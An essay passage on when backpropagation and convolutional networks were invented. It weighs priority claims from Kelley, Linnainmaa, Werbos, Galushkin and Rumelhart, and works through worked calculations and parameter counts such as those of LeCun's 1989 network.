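# When were the main neural network methods invented? Rediscovery, priority disputes and the measurement of lags

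## What counts as the date of an invention?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Three methods did much to make them useful. Backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each part of a network to reduce its errors. Convolutional networks detect the same small patterns at every position of an image or a sequence. Gated recurrence lets a network that processes a sequence one step at a time keep some information and discard the rest. Researchers devised all three more than once, and they still argue about who was first.

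Backpropagation has at least five candidate dates because the word "invented" can refer to several events. In 1960 Henry J. Kelley published a forerunner of the method in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general procedure in a master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos touched on neural networks in his 1974 thesis, and in 1982 he published a proposal to train them this way. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) then showed a wide readership what the method could do. The first four dates appear in Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). Schmidhuber took part in much of this history and acknowledges that writing it may look like a conflict of interest.

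### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called "hidden" layers, and nobody specifies what their units should compute. Training changes only the weights. The University of Houston's *Backpropagation*, an audio feature for general listeners, compares the weights to millions of adjustable knobs, each controlling how strongly one unit influences another.

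Training uses examples with known answers. The training error is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, often a sum of squared differences. The gradient of the error is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights, (∂E/∂w₁, …, ∂E/∂wₙ), where E is the error and n is the number of weights. Each derivative is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

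In the strict sense, backpropagation computes the gradient, which is how the error changes with each weight, in one backward pass through the network from output to input. The term is also used more loosely. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) introduces backpropagation as learning by gradient descent, with the backward pass supplying the gradient. Gradient descent apparently goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847, so the looser sense combines methods of very different ages.

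The other two methods concern a network's layout. A convolutional network applies small local filters across an image or sequence, using the same weights at every position (weight sharing). A recurrent network feeds its state at one step into the next, which gives it a memory. A gate is a computed multiplier that sets how much of a signal or stored state passes on, from almost none when it is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1.

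### Three ways to date a method, and a payoff

First appearance is the date of the earliest known document that contains the method, whatever its purpose and however few people read it. Somebody has to read the document closely enough to confirm that the method is there, and later recollections can't substitute for it. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that Gerardi Ostrowski was using the reverse mode on models of chemical processes some five years before Linnainmaa thought of it. But the publication he points to dates from 1971, so Linnainmaa has the earlier first appearance. A first appearance can only be revised to an earlier date, if someone finds an older document.

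A working demonstration is the first reported run in which the method learned a task that showed its value. The evidence has to be an experiment with a stated task and a result, such as the finding of Rumelhart and colleagues that hidden units came to represent important features of the task. Running code is not enough. Linnainmaa's thesis contained a FORTRAN program, as Schmidhuber (2014) notes in *Who invented backpropagation?*, but Linnainmaa was estimating rounding errors and no network learned anything. The economist Simon Kuznets further distinguished between an invention that works and one that is worth using. In *Inventive Activity*, Kuznets (1962) wrote that a patented device must do what its inventor claims, but "technical feasibility is a far cry from economic usefulness".

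Because of that gap, we need a third date, that of the usable recipe, which is the first published set of details with which others could reliably get good results. The step size, the starting weights and the amount of data can all decide whether a sound method succeeds. This date is the hardest to fix because the evidence has to come from replications and adoption by groups with no tie to the inventor. It can also differ from one kind of network to another. Schmidhuber recalls that, until his group trained networks with many layers by plain backpropagation on graphics processors in 2010, many researchers thought such networks needed a preliminary round of training without labelled answers. If he is right, the usable recipe for deep networks came 24 years after the 1986 paper and used the same basic algorithm.

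The payoff is the large-scale success or product at which the count of years stops. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, could use the first commercial operation of each process. For neural networks, the payoff could be a contest victory, a benchmark record or a product with millions of users, and people who dispute the date of an invention often dispute the date of its payoff too.

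### Priority and influence

The first person to invent a method has priority, but the influence often belongs to someone else, from whom later users learned it. Press reports have credited Geoffrey Hinton with inventing backpropagation. In a Reddit post that Synced (2020) reported, Hinton called this "completely wrong" and a rare case of an academic who feels he has too much credit. Linnainmaa had priority but little early influence. Griewank writes that Linnainmaa never promoted his procedure as a way to get gradients with little computation, and that it drew little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

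A paper can also influence its own field without reaching others. Griewank, who worked on numerical methods, reinvented the procedure in the summer of 1987, less than a year after the *Nature* paper. A colleague had challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

The choice between the two depends on what one wants to explain. Kuznets pointed out that a measure of inventive effort should count every independent invention, while a measure of the stock of knowledge should count only real additions to it. For the second purpose, an independent invention "may be unborn" if it has not become widely known. By the same reasoning, 1970 is a sensible date for asking when somebody could have conceived backpropagation, but a poor one for asking how long neural network researchers took to use a method they already had.

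### Kuhn's oxygen

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought that such questions often have no answer. His example, in the 1962 chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, was the discovery of oxygen. The Swedish apothecary C. W. Scheele was the earliest claimant to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published too late to affect anyone, so Kuhn set him aside. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was common air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the time thought burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier reported in 1775 that it was air itself in a purer state, and by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. He still tied it to a "principle of acidity", an idea that chemists did not abandon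 until after 1810.

Kuhn argued that discovering a new sort of thing requires recognizing both that something is there and what it is. Priestley recognized only that something was there. When the two recognitions happen at different times, discovery is a process, and any single date within its limits (roughly 1774 to 1777 for oxygen) is arbitrary.

This may not hold for methods. Kuhn called the distinction between discovery and invention "exceedingly artificial", but by inventions he meant new theories, so his remark does not settle the question for procedures. He also allowed that when all the relevant concepts are ready in advance, people can recognize that something exists and what it is in the same instant. Linnainmaa's case looks much like that. He told Griewank that the idea came to him one afternoon in 1970, in a Copenhagen park. Derivatives and the rules for combining them were centuries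 old, and he knew exactly what his procedure computed, whereas Priestley never accepted that his gas was a distinct species.

A bare procedure can have a date, but a training method for neural networks is more than a procedure. Someone has to see that the quantity to differentiate is a network's error and that the variables are its weights. Someone also has to discover by experiment whether following that gradient trains the network usefully, because the algebra doesn't settle it, and that discovery took time. Kuhn's argument about oxygen seems to apply to backpropagation in this fuller sense, but the uncertainty spans 1960 to 1986 rather than three years, which is long enough to matter to anyone who counts in decades. Even Schmidhuber, who firmly advocates 1970, once headed his entry on backpropagation "1970 ± a Decade or so", in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline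 1962-2013* (2013).

### When are two methods the same?

Dating a method's first appearance means judging whether an old document contains "the same" method as the modern one. The more loosely the method is described, the earlier the date. For example, some people hold that backpropagation is just the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz set down in 1676. Under this rule, if a depends on b and b depends on c, the derivative of a with respect to c is the derivative of a with respect to b times the derivative of b with respect to c. Schmidhuber objects that backpropagation is an efficient way of applying the rule to big networks, and that there are also many inefficient ways.

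Griewank has an example small enough to check by hand. Start with two inputs, u₀ and u₁. Compute u₂ from both of them, then u₃ from u₁ and u₂, then the result u₄ from u₂ and u₃. Write d₄₂ for the derivative of the last step with respect to u₂, and so on. A direct use of the chain rule follows every path from an input to the result, multiplies the derivatives along the path, and adds up the paths:

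∂u₄/∂u₀ = d₄₂d₂₀ + d₄₃d₃₂d₂₀

∂u₄/∂u₁ = d₄₂d₂₁ + d₄₃d₃₂d₂₁ + d₄₃d₃₁

That takes seven multiplications, some of them repeats. The backward procedure begins at the result and stores, for each earlier quantity, its total effect on the result (the symbols with a bar):

ū₃ = d₄₃

ū₂ = d₄₂ + ū₃d₃₂

ū₁ = ū₂d₂₁ + ū₃d₃₁

ū₀ = ū₂d₂₀

The last two lines give the same two derivatives with four multiplications. This saves little work here, but the work of following every path typically grows exponentially with depth. A network with one input, one output and ten hidden layers of ten fully connected units has ten billion paths but only 920 connections, and the backward pass processes each connection once. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would avoid the chain rule, but with a million weights it would take a million and one runs. The backward pass computes the whole gradient with a small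 multiple of the computation needed for one run.

The description should therefore include efficiency, since nobody could train a large network without it. This rules out 1676 but not 1960, because the control theorists of the 1960s also passed derivatives back efficiently from each stage to the one before. According to Schmidhuber, they did not explicitly treat links that skip stages or the computation saved when most links are missing, though he added in 2014 that such refinements perhaps seemed obvious to them. A plain layered network has no links that skip stages, so a reader thinking only of such networks could reasonably say that the papers of the 1960s contain backpropagation.

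The same difficulty arises when the earlier method is the more general one. Linnainmaa's procedure is now called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. It works backward from one output to compute its derivatives with respect to all inputs, for any calculation made up of differentiable steps. Backpropagation is one case of it. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) describes the later history as applying the reverse mode to neural networks and rebranding it. On that view, Werbos and Rumelhart found a use for an existing invention, but someone who thinks that seeing the use was the hard part would credit them with an invention of their own.

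### Where a lag begins

The date of an invention matters because lags are measured from it. A lag is the number of years from a chosen invention date to a chosen payoff. People use long lags in the history of neural networks as evidence about what held the methods back, particularly for the claim that computers were too slow.

Enos faced this problem with the Burton process, which made motor gasoline by splitting the large molecules of heavy oil and went into commercial operation in 1913. He listed two source inventions: an 1889 patent on distilling oil under heat and pressure, and William Burton's specification of about 1910, which applied the treatment to a narrower cut of the crude. The lag is 24 years from the first and about 3 from the second, and Enos called his selection "quite arbitrary". If we date backpropagation's practical success to 2012, when the network AlexNet won the ImageNet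 image-recognition contest, the lag is 52 years from Kelley's paper and 26 from the one in *Nature*.

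## When was backpropagation invented?

About ten people or groups wrote down some form of backpropagation between 1960 and 1986. They worked on subjects as different as flight paths and rounding errors, and their notation varies so much that it is hard to see what their methods share without working through the calculation once.

### The backward pass in numbers

Griewank's example with five quantities comes from Linnainmaa's own work. Linnainmaa (1976), in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error*, drew the graph for a program of two statements: z := x + y, then z := z − z/y. With u₀ for x and u₁ for y, the single operations are:

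u₂ = u₀ + u₁

u₃ = u₂ / u₁

u₄ = u₂ − u₃

Suppose u₀ = 4 and u₁ = 2. Running the program forward gives u₂ = 6, u₃ = 3 and u₄ = 3. Each operation has local derivatives, which depend only on its operands. For the addition, d₂₀ = 1 and d₂₁ = 1. For the division, d₃₂ = 1/u₁ = 0.5 and d₃₁ = −u₂/u₁² = −1.5. For the subtraction, d₄₂ = 1 and d₄₃ = −1.

The backward pass finds ū for every quantity, meaning the rate at which the final result changes when that quantity changes. For the result itself, ū₄ = 1. Any earlier quantity can affect the result only through the operations that use it. So we take each operation that uses it, multiply that operation's ū by the local derivative, and add up the products:

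ūⱼ = Σ ūᵢdᵢⱼ, summed over every i that uses j

Working from the end, this gives:

ū₃ = 1 × (−1) = −1

ū₂ = 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

ū₁ = 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × (−1.5) = 2

ū₀ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Ordinary calculus gives the same answer. The program computes x + y − x/y − 1, whose derivatives are 1 − 1/y = 0.5 with respect to x and 1 + x/y² = 2 with respect to y.

A neural network is a larger graph of the same kind, with the error E as its final result. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, unit j adds up its weighted inputs, xⱼ = Σ yᵢwⱼᵢ, and puts out yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)), an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If tⱼ is the output that unit j should have given, the error on one example is E = ½ Σ (yⱼ − tⱼ)². The backward pass then has four steps:

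∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − tⱼ (for output units)

∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ × yᵢ

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ × wⱼᵢ

The last step gives ∂E/∂y for the units one layer down, so the program can repeat from the second step until it reaches the input.

For example, suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when it should give 1. Then ∂E/∂y is −0.2, and ∂E/∂x is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032. If a hidden unit with output 0.5 feeds the output unit through a weight of 3, the derivative for that weight is −0.032 × 0.5 = −0.016. The hidden unit's ∂E/∂y is −0.032 × 3 = −0.096, although nobody specified what its output should be. The last two derivatives are negative, so increasing the weight or the hidden unit's output would lower the error.

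### What the backward pass costs

The forward pass uses one multiplication for each weight, yᵢ times wⱼᵢ. The backward pass uses two, one to compute the derivative of the error with respect to the weight and one to pass the error down to the unit below. Computing the gradient, including the forward pass, therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and this ratio does not grow with the number of weights.

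Griewank's general argument is that every elementary operation in the forward calculation has one matching step in the backward calculation, and that for a fixed set of operations, the extra work this step can take is limited. If the calculation uses only polynomial operations and we count only multiplications, the ratio is exactly three. Other ways of counting give other constants. Philip Wolfe, a specialist in optimization, wrote in 1982 that the ratio was usually 1.5, while Baydin and colleagues give a typical range of 2 to 3 and a guaranteed maximum of 6.

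The alternative, called differencing, is to change each weight in turn and rerun the network. This needs an extra run for every weight. It also loses accuracy, because a large change gives a crude approximation and a small one magnifies rounding errors. Baydin and colleagues think that the inaccuracy would be tolerable in neural networks and that the number of runs is the real obstacle.

The network that Yann LeCun's group trained to read handwritten digits in 1989 had 9,760 adjustable weights. Differencing would need 9,761 forward passes to compute one gradient, while backpropagation needs the equivalent of roughly three, making it about 3,250 times faster. If a forward pass took one second, a single small adjustment of the weights would take three seconds with backpropagation and two hours and 43 minutes with differencing. This estimate assumes that multiplications by weights take up nearly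 all the time and that differencing reruns the whole network for each weight. A careful programmer could rerun only the layers above the changed weight, which would reduce the advantage somewhat. If backpropagation took the equivalent of six forward passes, its upper limit, it would still be about 1,600 times faster than differencing with full reruns.

The saving in computation depends on having a single final result. Griewank's counterexample is a function that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a sine, and multiplies the result by a different constant for each output. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the function needs about 2,000 multiplications but has a million derivatives, and no method can compute a million different numbers in a few thousand operations. Training a network avoids this problem because the error is one number, however many outputs the network has.

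Backpropagation also needs memory because the backward pass uses the values from the forward pass in reverse order. The computer has to store values for every operation or recalculate them.

### Control theory, 1960 to 1962

Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 wanted the best way to steer a system through time, such as an aircraft along a flight path. Suppose the state of the system at step t is sₜ and the control setting is aₜ, and that together they determine the next state. A cost J, such as the distance from the target, depends on the final state. To improve the controls, one needs to know how J changes with each of them:

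∂J/∂sₜ = ∂J/∂sₜ₊₁ × ∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ

∂J/∂aₜ = ∂J/∂sₜ₊₁ × ∂sₜ₊₁/∂aₜ

The calculation starts at the final state and works back to the first. Its equations are those of a plain layered network, with layers in place of time steps and weights in place of controls. The same idea appears in continuous time in the maximum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, which Baydin and colleagues call the essence of the reverse mode. Griewank notes that computing the gradient this way takes at most twice the effort of the forward calculation.

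Schmidhuber writes that Kelley and Bryson applied the chain rule repeatedly in the manner of dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages from the last to the first. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus published a simpler derivation that used only the chain rule. None of this work was about neural networks or learning from examples, and it dealt with chains of stages rather than arbitrary graphs. Dreyfus came closer in 1973, when he used the method to adapt a system's control parameters, which Schmidhuber equates with weights.

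Neural network researchers took a long time to trace their method back this far. Baydin and colleagues report that in 1989 Robert Hecht-Nielsen named Werbos's thesis and a 1969 control textbook by Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho as the earliest known instances of backpropagation. The textbook came out nine years after Kelley's paper.

### Rosenblatt's name and Amari's network

The name is older than the method's use in neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning machine called the perceptron, wrote about "back-propagating errors" in a 1962 book. His units switched from 0 to 1 when their input crossed a threshold. The derivative of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so there was no useful gradient to send back. Rosenblatt instead used rules of thumb to decide how much of the error to assign to each hidden unit. He also found that training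 became unstable unless the first layer changed more slowly than the second. Schmidhuber and other historians treat this as a different procedure, so 1962 is the date of the term only.

Shun-Ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician, has a better claim. In 1967 he proposed training all layers of a network together by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small group of examples. Schmidhuber reports that Amari and his student Saito then trained a network with five layers, two of them adjustable, to separate classes that no single layer could separate. If so, a network was learning useful hidden features by gradient descent almost twenty years before the *Nature* paper.

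Gradient descent can use a gradient from any source, so Amari's proposal is not the same as an efficient backward pass. Schmidhuber himself distinguishes the two, writing that backpropagation is generally more efficient than Amari's approach. Amari and Saito's network had only two adjustable layers, so even an inefficient calculation would have been practical. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence of how early people could train hidden units, but weaker evidence of when backpropagation was invented.

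Networks with hidden layers could be trained without gradient descent. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, were building networks one layer at a time, fitting each new layer by regression. By 1971 one of these networks had eight layers.

### Linnainmaa and rounding errors

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation adds a small local error. Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each local error contributes to the error in the final answer. To a first approximation, the final error is a weighted sum of the local errors, where each weight is the derivative of the final answer with respect to the result of that step. These derivatives are the ū values in the worked example.

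His 1976 paper describes the backward pass as Algorithm T. During the forward calculation, the computer saves five numbers for every operation: the storage locations of the result and its two operands, and the two local derivatives. Algorithm T then reads these records in reverse order. For each record, it multiplies the result's accumulated coefficient by each local derivative and adds each product to the corresponding operand's coefficient. This works for any sequence of elementary operations, including a neural network, even when the program reuses a quantity several steps later.

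Linnainmaa tested the algorithm on a Burroughs B6700 computer, with a polynomial of degree 1,000. Finding the value and all the coefficients took about 20 times as long as finding the value alone, much more than the theoretical ratio of three. Most of the extra time apparently went on bookkeeping, and he thought a lower-level programming language might halve the measured ratio. The algorithm was still about fifty times faster than differencing, which would have needed 1,003 evaluations because the polynomial has 1,002 inputs.

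He concluded that the method was efficient enough for testing the stability of numerical algorithms, but that its storage needs made it hard to justify in routine computing. He also suggested using the coefficients to find the most critical steps of a calculation. He did not propose changing the inputs to reduce the final result, as training does, and he did not mention neural networks.

The 1970 date rests on Linnainmaa's master's thesis, written in Finnish. In a 1976 paper in English, he described his methods as "a further development" of those in the thesis and in a 1972 paper by his supervisor, Martti Tienari, so the 1976 paper alone cannot prove that Algorithm T existed in 1970. Griewank, who interviewed Linnainmaa, credits the thesis with the reverse mode, and Schmidhuber cites FORTRAN code in it. Their agreement makes 1970 a well-supported date, although the method was not available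 in English until 1976.

According to Griewank's account, Ostrowski (or Ostrovskii), who worked on chemical processes, made the discovery in about 1965. He could still take priority over Linnainmaa if a document from that time turned up. Schmidhuber lists the work under its publication year, 1971, and calls it closely related to Linnainmaa's. Ostrowski and his co-authors also suggested saving memory by storing some intermediate values and recomputing the rest.

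According to Griewank's survey, Gary Hachtel and colleagues were already computing gradients in reverse in the 1960s to optimize electronic circuits. Weather forecasters and oceanographers were also early users of the method. They adjusted a model's starting conditions until its output matched past observations, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

### Werbos and Galushkin, 1974

Werbos came to the method from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to achieve goals. In the Mind Matters interview *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he recalled that such a system needed a part that learned how the world works, and that he developed backpropagation for this part. He said he proposed it to his thesis committee at Harvard in 1972, but he was recalling this almost fifty years later. If the written proposal survives and contains the method, it would predate the thesis.

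Werbos's 1974 thesis was mainly about statistical forecasting in the social sciences. Baydin and colleagues credit him with a more formal version of the control theorists' method, in which the variables are ordered so that each depends only on those before it. A general backward pass requires this ordering. The thesis also connected the method to neural networks, though Schmidhuber finds only "some preliminary, NN-specific discussion" in one subsection.

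Werbos made the connection explicit in a later paper, which Schmidhuber regards as the first application of efficient backpropagation specifically to neural networks. Schmidhuber dated the paper 1981 in his 2014 list and 1982 in his 2022 history. It comes from a conference held in New York from August 31 to September 4, 1981, according to the notes to a podcast episode, *The Backpropagation method, Paul Werbos (1980)*. The proceedings appeared the following year. (The 1980 in the episode's title seems to be a mistake.) Griewank adds that Werbos compared calculating derivatives forward and backward for systems that change over time, and considered how parallel computers would affect the comparison.

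Alexander Galushkin's book *Synthesis of Multi-Layer Pattern Recognition Systems*, published in Moscow in 1974, may deserve equal standing with the thesis. According to *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Galushkin derived the gradient of the classification error for a network with any number of hidden layers, and calculated it step by step from the output back to the input. The appendices reportedly contain classifiers with two and three layers of S-shaped units that learned small artificial problems. The book was intended for engineers working on machine vision and on systems for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. It had a print run of 8,000 copies, in Russian only.

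If the description is accurate, Galushkin had both the efficient method and a small demonstration on neural networks twelve years before the *Nature* paper. But the essay is a poor basis for such a large claim. It advocates renaming the algorithm "Galushkin's Method" and lists only the book as a source. It also dates the term "backpropagation" to 1986, without mentioning Rosenblatt's earlier wording.

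The essay's argument for putting Galushkin ahead of Werbos is also weak. The book went to the printer on February 28, 1974, and Werbos defended his thesis that August. The essay concludes that this six-month gap rules out independent discovery, but two people can easily find the same thing six months apart, particularly when one of them publishes only in Russian. Werbos also says he had proposed his method two years earlier. The essay mentions papers by Vanyushin, Galushkin and Tyukhov from 1972 and 1973 that could push the Soviet date back further. Until someone who reads Russian and knows the mathematics checks the book and those papers, 1974 is a plausible but not established date for Galushkin.

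### From Speelpenning to LeCun, 1980 to 1985

Before 1980, people using the reverse mode had to work out the backward steps by hand or record them with special code. Bert Speelpenning came to it through work on compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine. His supervisor, Bill Gear, had asked him to generate efficient code for derivatives in a difficult class of differential equations. Baydin and colleagues credit him with the first fully automatic version, which took a program in a general-purpose language and produced the backward calculation. Although Speelpenning was not training neural networks, his work matters to their history because modern neural network software also automates this calculation, which saves researchers from deriving new equations every time they change a network's design.

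Theorists soon rediscovered the method. Many computer scientists know it as the Baur–Strassen method, after a 1983 paper by Walter Baur and Volker Strassen on functions computed using only basic arithmetic.

In 1985 David Parker published a version of backpropagation for neural networks in a report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Yann LeCun presented another in a paper at a conference in France. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* acknowledges both for independently discovering "variants on the learning procedure". Baydin and colleagues report that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making their own discovery, and that Parker found Werbos's earlier work. By then several groups were looking for a way to train hidden units, and the method was likely to spread whoever published it first.

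### What the 1986 experiments showed

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their work twice in 1986, as a four-page letter in *Nature* and as a longer book chapter. The chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, begins with the limits of networks that connect inputs directly to outputs. Such networks have no internal representation, so they rely on the coding the outside world provides and give similar outputs for similar inputs. This is a handicap when a small change in the input should reverse the answer.

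Detecting mirror symmetry is a task of this kind. In the *Nature* paper, the network received a row of six binary digits and had to decide whether the right half mirrored the left. Changing one digit makes a symmetric row asymmetric, yet no single digit is evidence for either answer. The network had two hidden units and one output unit, and it learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows.

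The network learned a solution that no one had programmed, and it was easy to interpret. Within each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image posithad equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetric row cancelled to zero and left both hidden units off. The output unit then switched on by default. The weights on each side of the center had sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows a different total that only its own mirror image could cancel. The two hidden units had the same weights with the signs reversed. Any asymmetric row therefore switched on one of them, which switched off the output.

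The experiment was also small. The network had 14 weights and three biases (adjustable constants that set each unit's threshold). Training took 91,200 presentations, or fewer than four million multiplications, not counting the evaluation of the S-shaped functions. The experiment showed that the network could build a useful representation, but it could not test how the network would handle new cases, because the training set included every possible row.

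A second task did test this, but only slightly. The researchers drew two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians, and turned them into 104 facts. Each fact linked two people by a relationship, such as Colin having an aunt called Jennifer. Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to produce the second person. It had five layers and roughly 600 weights. After training for 1,500 sweeps on 100 of the facts, it answered the other four correctly.

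The family-tree network's hidden units were more persuasive than its score. The input had a separate unit for each person and contained no information about nationality, age or family. After training, one of the six hidden units that represented people mainly distinguished English from Italian. Another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded their branch of the family. Because most of the units ignored nationality, each English person had nearly the same representation as the corresponding Italian, and what the network learned from one tree helped it with the other.

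Four test questions are too few to measure how well a method generalizes, and the researchers had designed the two trees to match. But the experiments showed that following the gradient could lead hidden units to something useful, which the algebra alone could not establish. The usual objection was that gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve but that is still far from the best. The researchers conceded that this could happen, but they had seen it only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more usually fixed it.

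They also explained how to train a recurrent network with the same method. Each time step becomes one layer of an ordinary network. The copies of a weight in different layers must stay equal, so the program averages their derivatives and changes all the copies by the same amount.

### A date for each criterion

The table below shows which candidates fit each criterion. First appearance has two rows because the general procedure existed before anyone is known to have applied it to neural networks.

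| Criterion | Best-supported date | Basis | Rival dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance, for any calculation | 1970 | Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors | 1960, if the stage-by-stage method of control theory counts; about 1965, if an early document by Ostrowski turns up |
| First appearance, for neural networks | 1974 | Werbos's thesis, which discusses them briefly | 1972, if Werbos's proposal or the Soviet papers contain the method; 1982, if a brief discussion is not enough |
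| Working demonstration | 1986 | The symmetry and family-tree networks | 1967–68, if gradient descent without an efficient backward pass counts; 1974, if Galushkin's examples are as described |
| Usable recipe | 1986 for networks with few layers | Published settings, followed by wide adoption | 2010 for networks with many layers |

The date of the usable recipe is the least settled. The *Nature* paper gave enough detail for others to repeat the work. For the symmetry task, the starting weights were random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and the step size was 0.1. Each weight change also included 90 percent of the previous change, which speeds up learning. However, settings that are good for a network with 14 weights may be poor for one with a million. By the middle of 1987, backpropagation was the most popular way to train networks with hidden layers, but its popularity doesn't show that people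 reliably got good results.

The 2010 date for networks with many layers comes from Schmidhuber, who has a stake in it because the turning point he chose is his own group's record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. He attributes the record to much faster training on graphics processors. If fast hardware is part of what made the method usable, dating it to 2010 already assumes that computing power mattered, so the date can't be independent evidence that slow computers caused the delay.

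## When was the convolutional network invented?

Different people contributed the four parts of a convolutional network: local filters, weight sharing, downsampling (which leaves later layers with fewer positions, so that small shifts in the image matter less) and training every layer by backpropagation. A Japanese network called the Neocognitron combined the first three by 1979. A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network with all four in 1989, and most of the dispute concerns the ten years in between.

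### How the parts work

Suppose a row of seven pixels has the brightness values 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is a bright bar on a dark background. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. Moving this filter along the row gives six outputs:

1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0

The 1 marks the left edge of the bar and the −1 marks the right edge. The filter is local because each output depends on only two neighboring pixels. Its weights are shared because the same two numbers serve at all six positions. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, the outputs move with it:

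0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0

The network then downsamples by keeping only the larger number in each successive pair. Both rows of outputs become 1, 0, 0, so the one-pixel shift no longer makes a difference. A shift of two pixels would still change the output, to 0, 1, 0. Removing the effect of larger shifts takes more downsampling, which is one reason to stack several layers.

For an image x, a filter with weights w and a bias b gives:

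y(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v) x(i + u, j + v), summed over every position (u, v) in the filter

The grid of outputs from one filter is called a feature map, and a layer usually has several. LeCun (2010) pointed out that shifting a layer's input shifts its output but leaves it otherwise unchanged. A layer can also downsample by moving its filters two pixels at a time instead of one.

Training treats a shared weight like the copies of a weight in a recurrent network, with one combined change for all positions.

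### 19,968 connections and 1,068 free parameters

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) provides the standard illustration of weight sharing. The network's input was a 16 by 16 pixel image. The first layer had 12 filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels and moving two pixels at a time, so each filter produced an 8 by 8 feature map. The layer therefore had 12 × 8 × 8 = 768 units.

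Each of the layer's 768 units had 25 connections to pixels and one to a bias, making 768 × 26 = 19,968 connections. But the 64 units in each of the 12 feature maps shared the same 25 filter weights, so there were only 12 × 25 = 300 different weights. Each unit had its own bias, which brings the total to 300 + 768 = 1,068 free parameters, or numbers that training can adjust independently. The programmer raphaelsenn, who rebuilt the network, reached the same total, and the demonstration website *LeCun 1989 CNN* also gives it.

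The next table compares this layer with other ways of connecting the same 768 units.

| Design of the first layer | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Every unit connects to every pixel | 197,376 |
| Local patches, no sharing | 19,968 |
| Local patches, shared weights, separate biases (1989) | 1,068 |
| Local patches, shared weights, one bias for each feature map (usual today) | 312 |

Local patches cut the number of parameters about tenfold, and weight sharing cut it almost another nineteenfold. Both save memory and make better use of limited data. Local patches also reduce the amount of calculation, but sharing does not, because every unit must still apply its filter. The layer needed 19,200 multiplications per image with or without sharing.

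The second layer worked in the same way and had 2,592 free parameters. The next layer had 30 units, each connected to every unit in the second layer, and 5,790 parameters. The ten output units had 310, bringing the total to 9,760. Nearly two thirds of these were in the last two layers, which did not share weights. Without weight sharing, the network would have had 64,660 parameters to learn from about 7,300 images.

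In a second paper that year, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) gave a general argument for this design. A network with fewer free parameters is more likely to handle new cases correctly, provided that it can still compute what the task requires. The designer therefore has to build in some knowledge of the problem. For images, this includes the fact that an edge detector that is useful in one corner will probably be useful in the others.

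### Two candidates from around 1960

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht traces convolutional networks to Bill Highleyman, an engineer who tried to automate the reading of handwritten digits at Bell Labs around 1960. In a Twitter thread that the pseudonymous writer gwern copied to a discussion forum, Recht listed "convolutional neural networks" among the inventions in Highleyman's doctoral project.

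Highleyman's own account, *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* (2017), doesn't support this. He recalled that a scanner turned each digit into a 12-by-12 grid of ones and zeros. For each of the 45 possible pairs of digits, the system multiplied each of the 144 grid values by its own weight, then added up the results and a constant. The sign of the total ruled out one digit of the pair. Highleyman collected digits from 50 people, used half the samples to set the weights and tested the system on the other half. It got 73 percent right, and Bell Labs ended the project.

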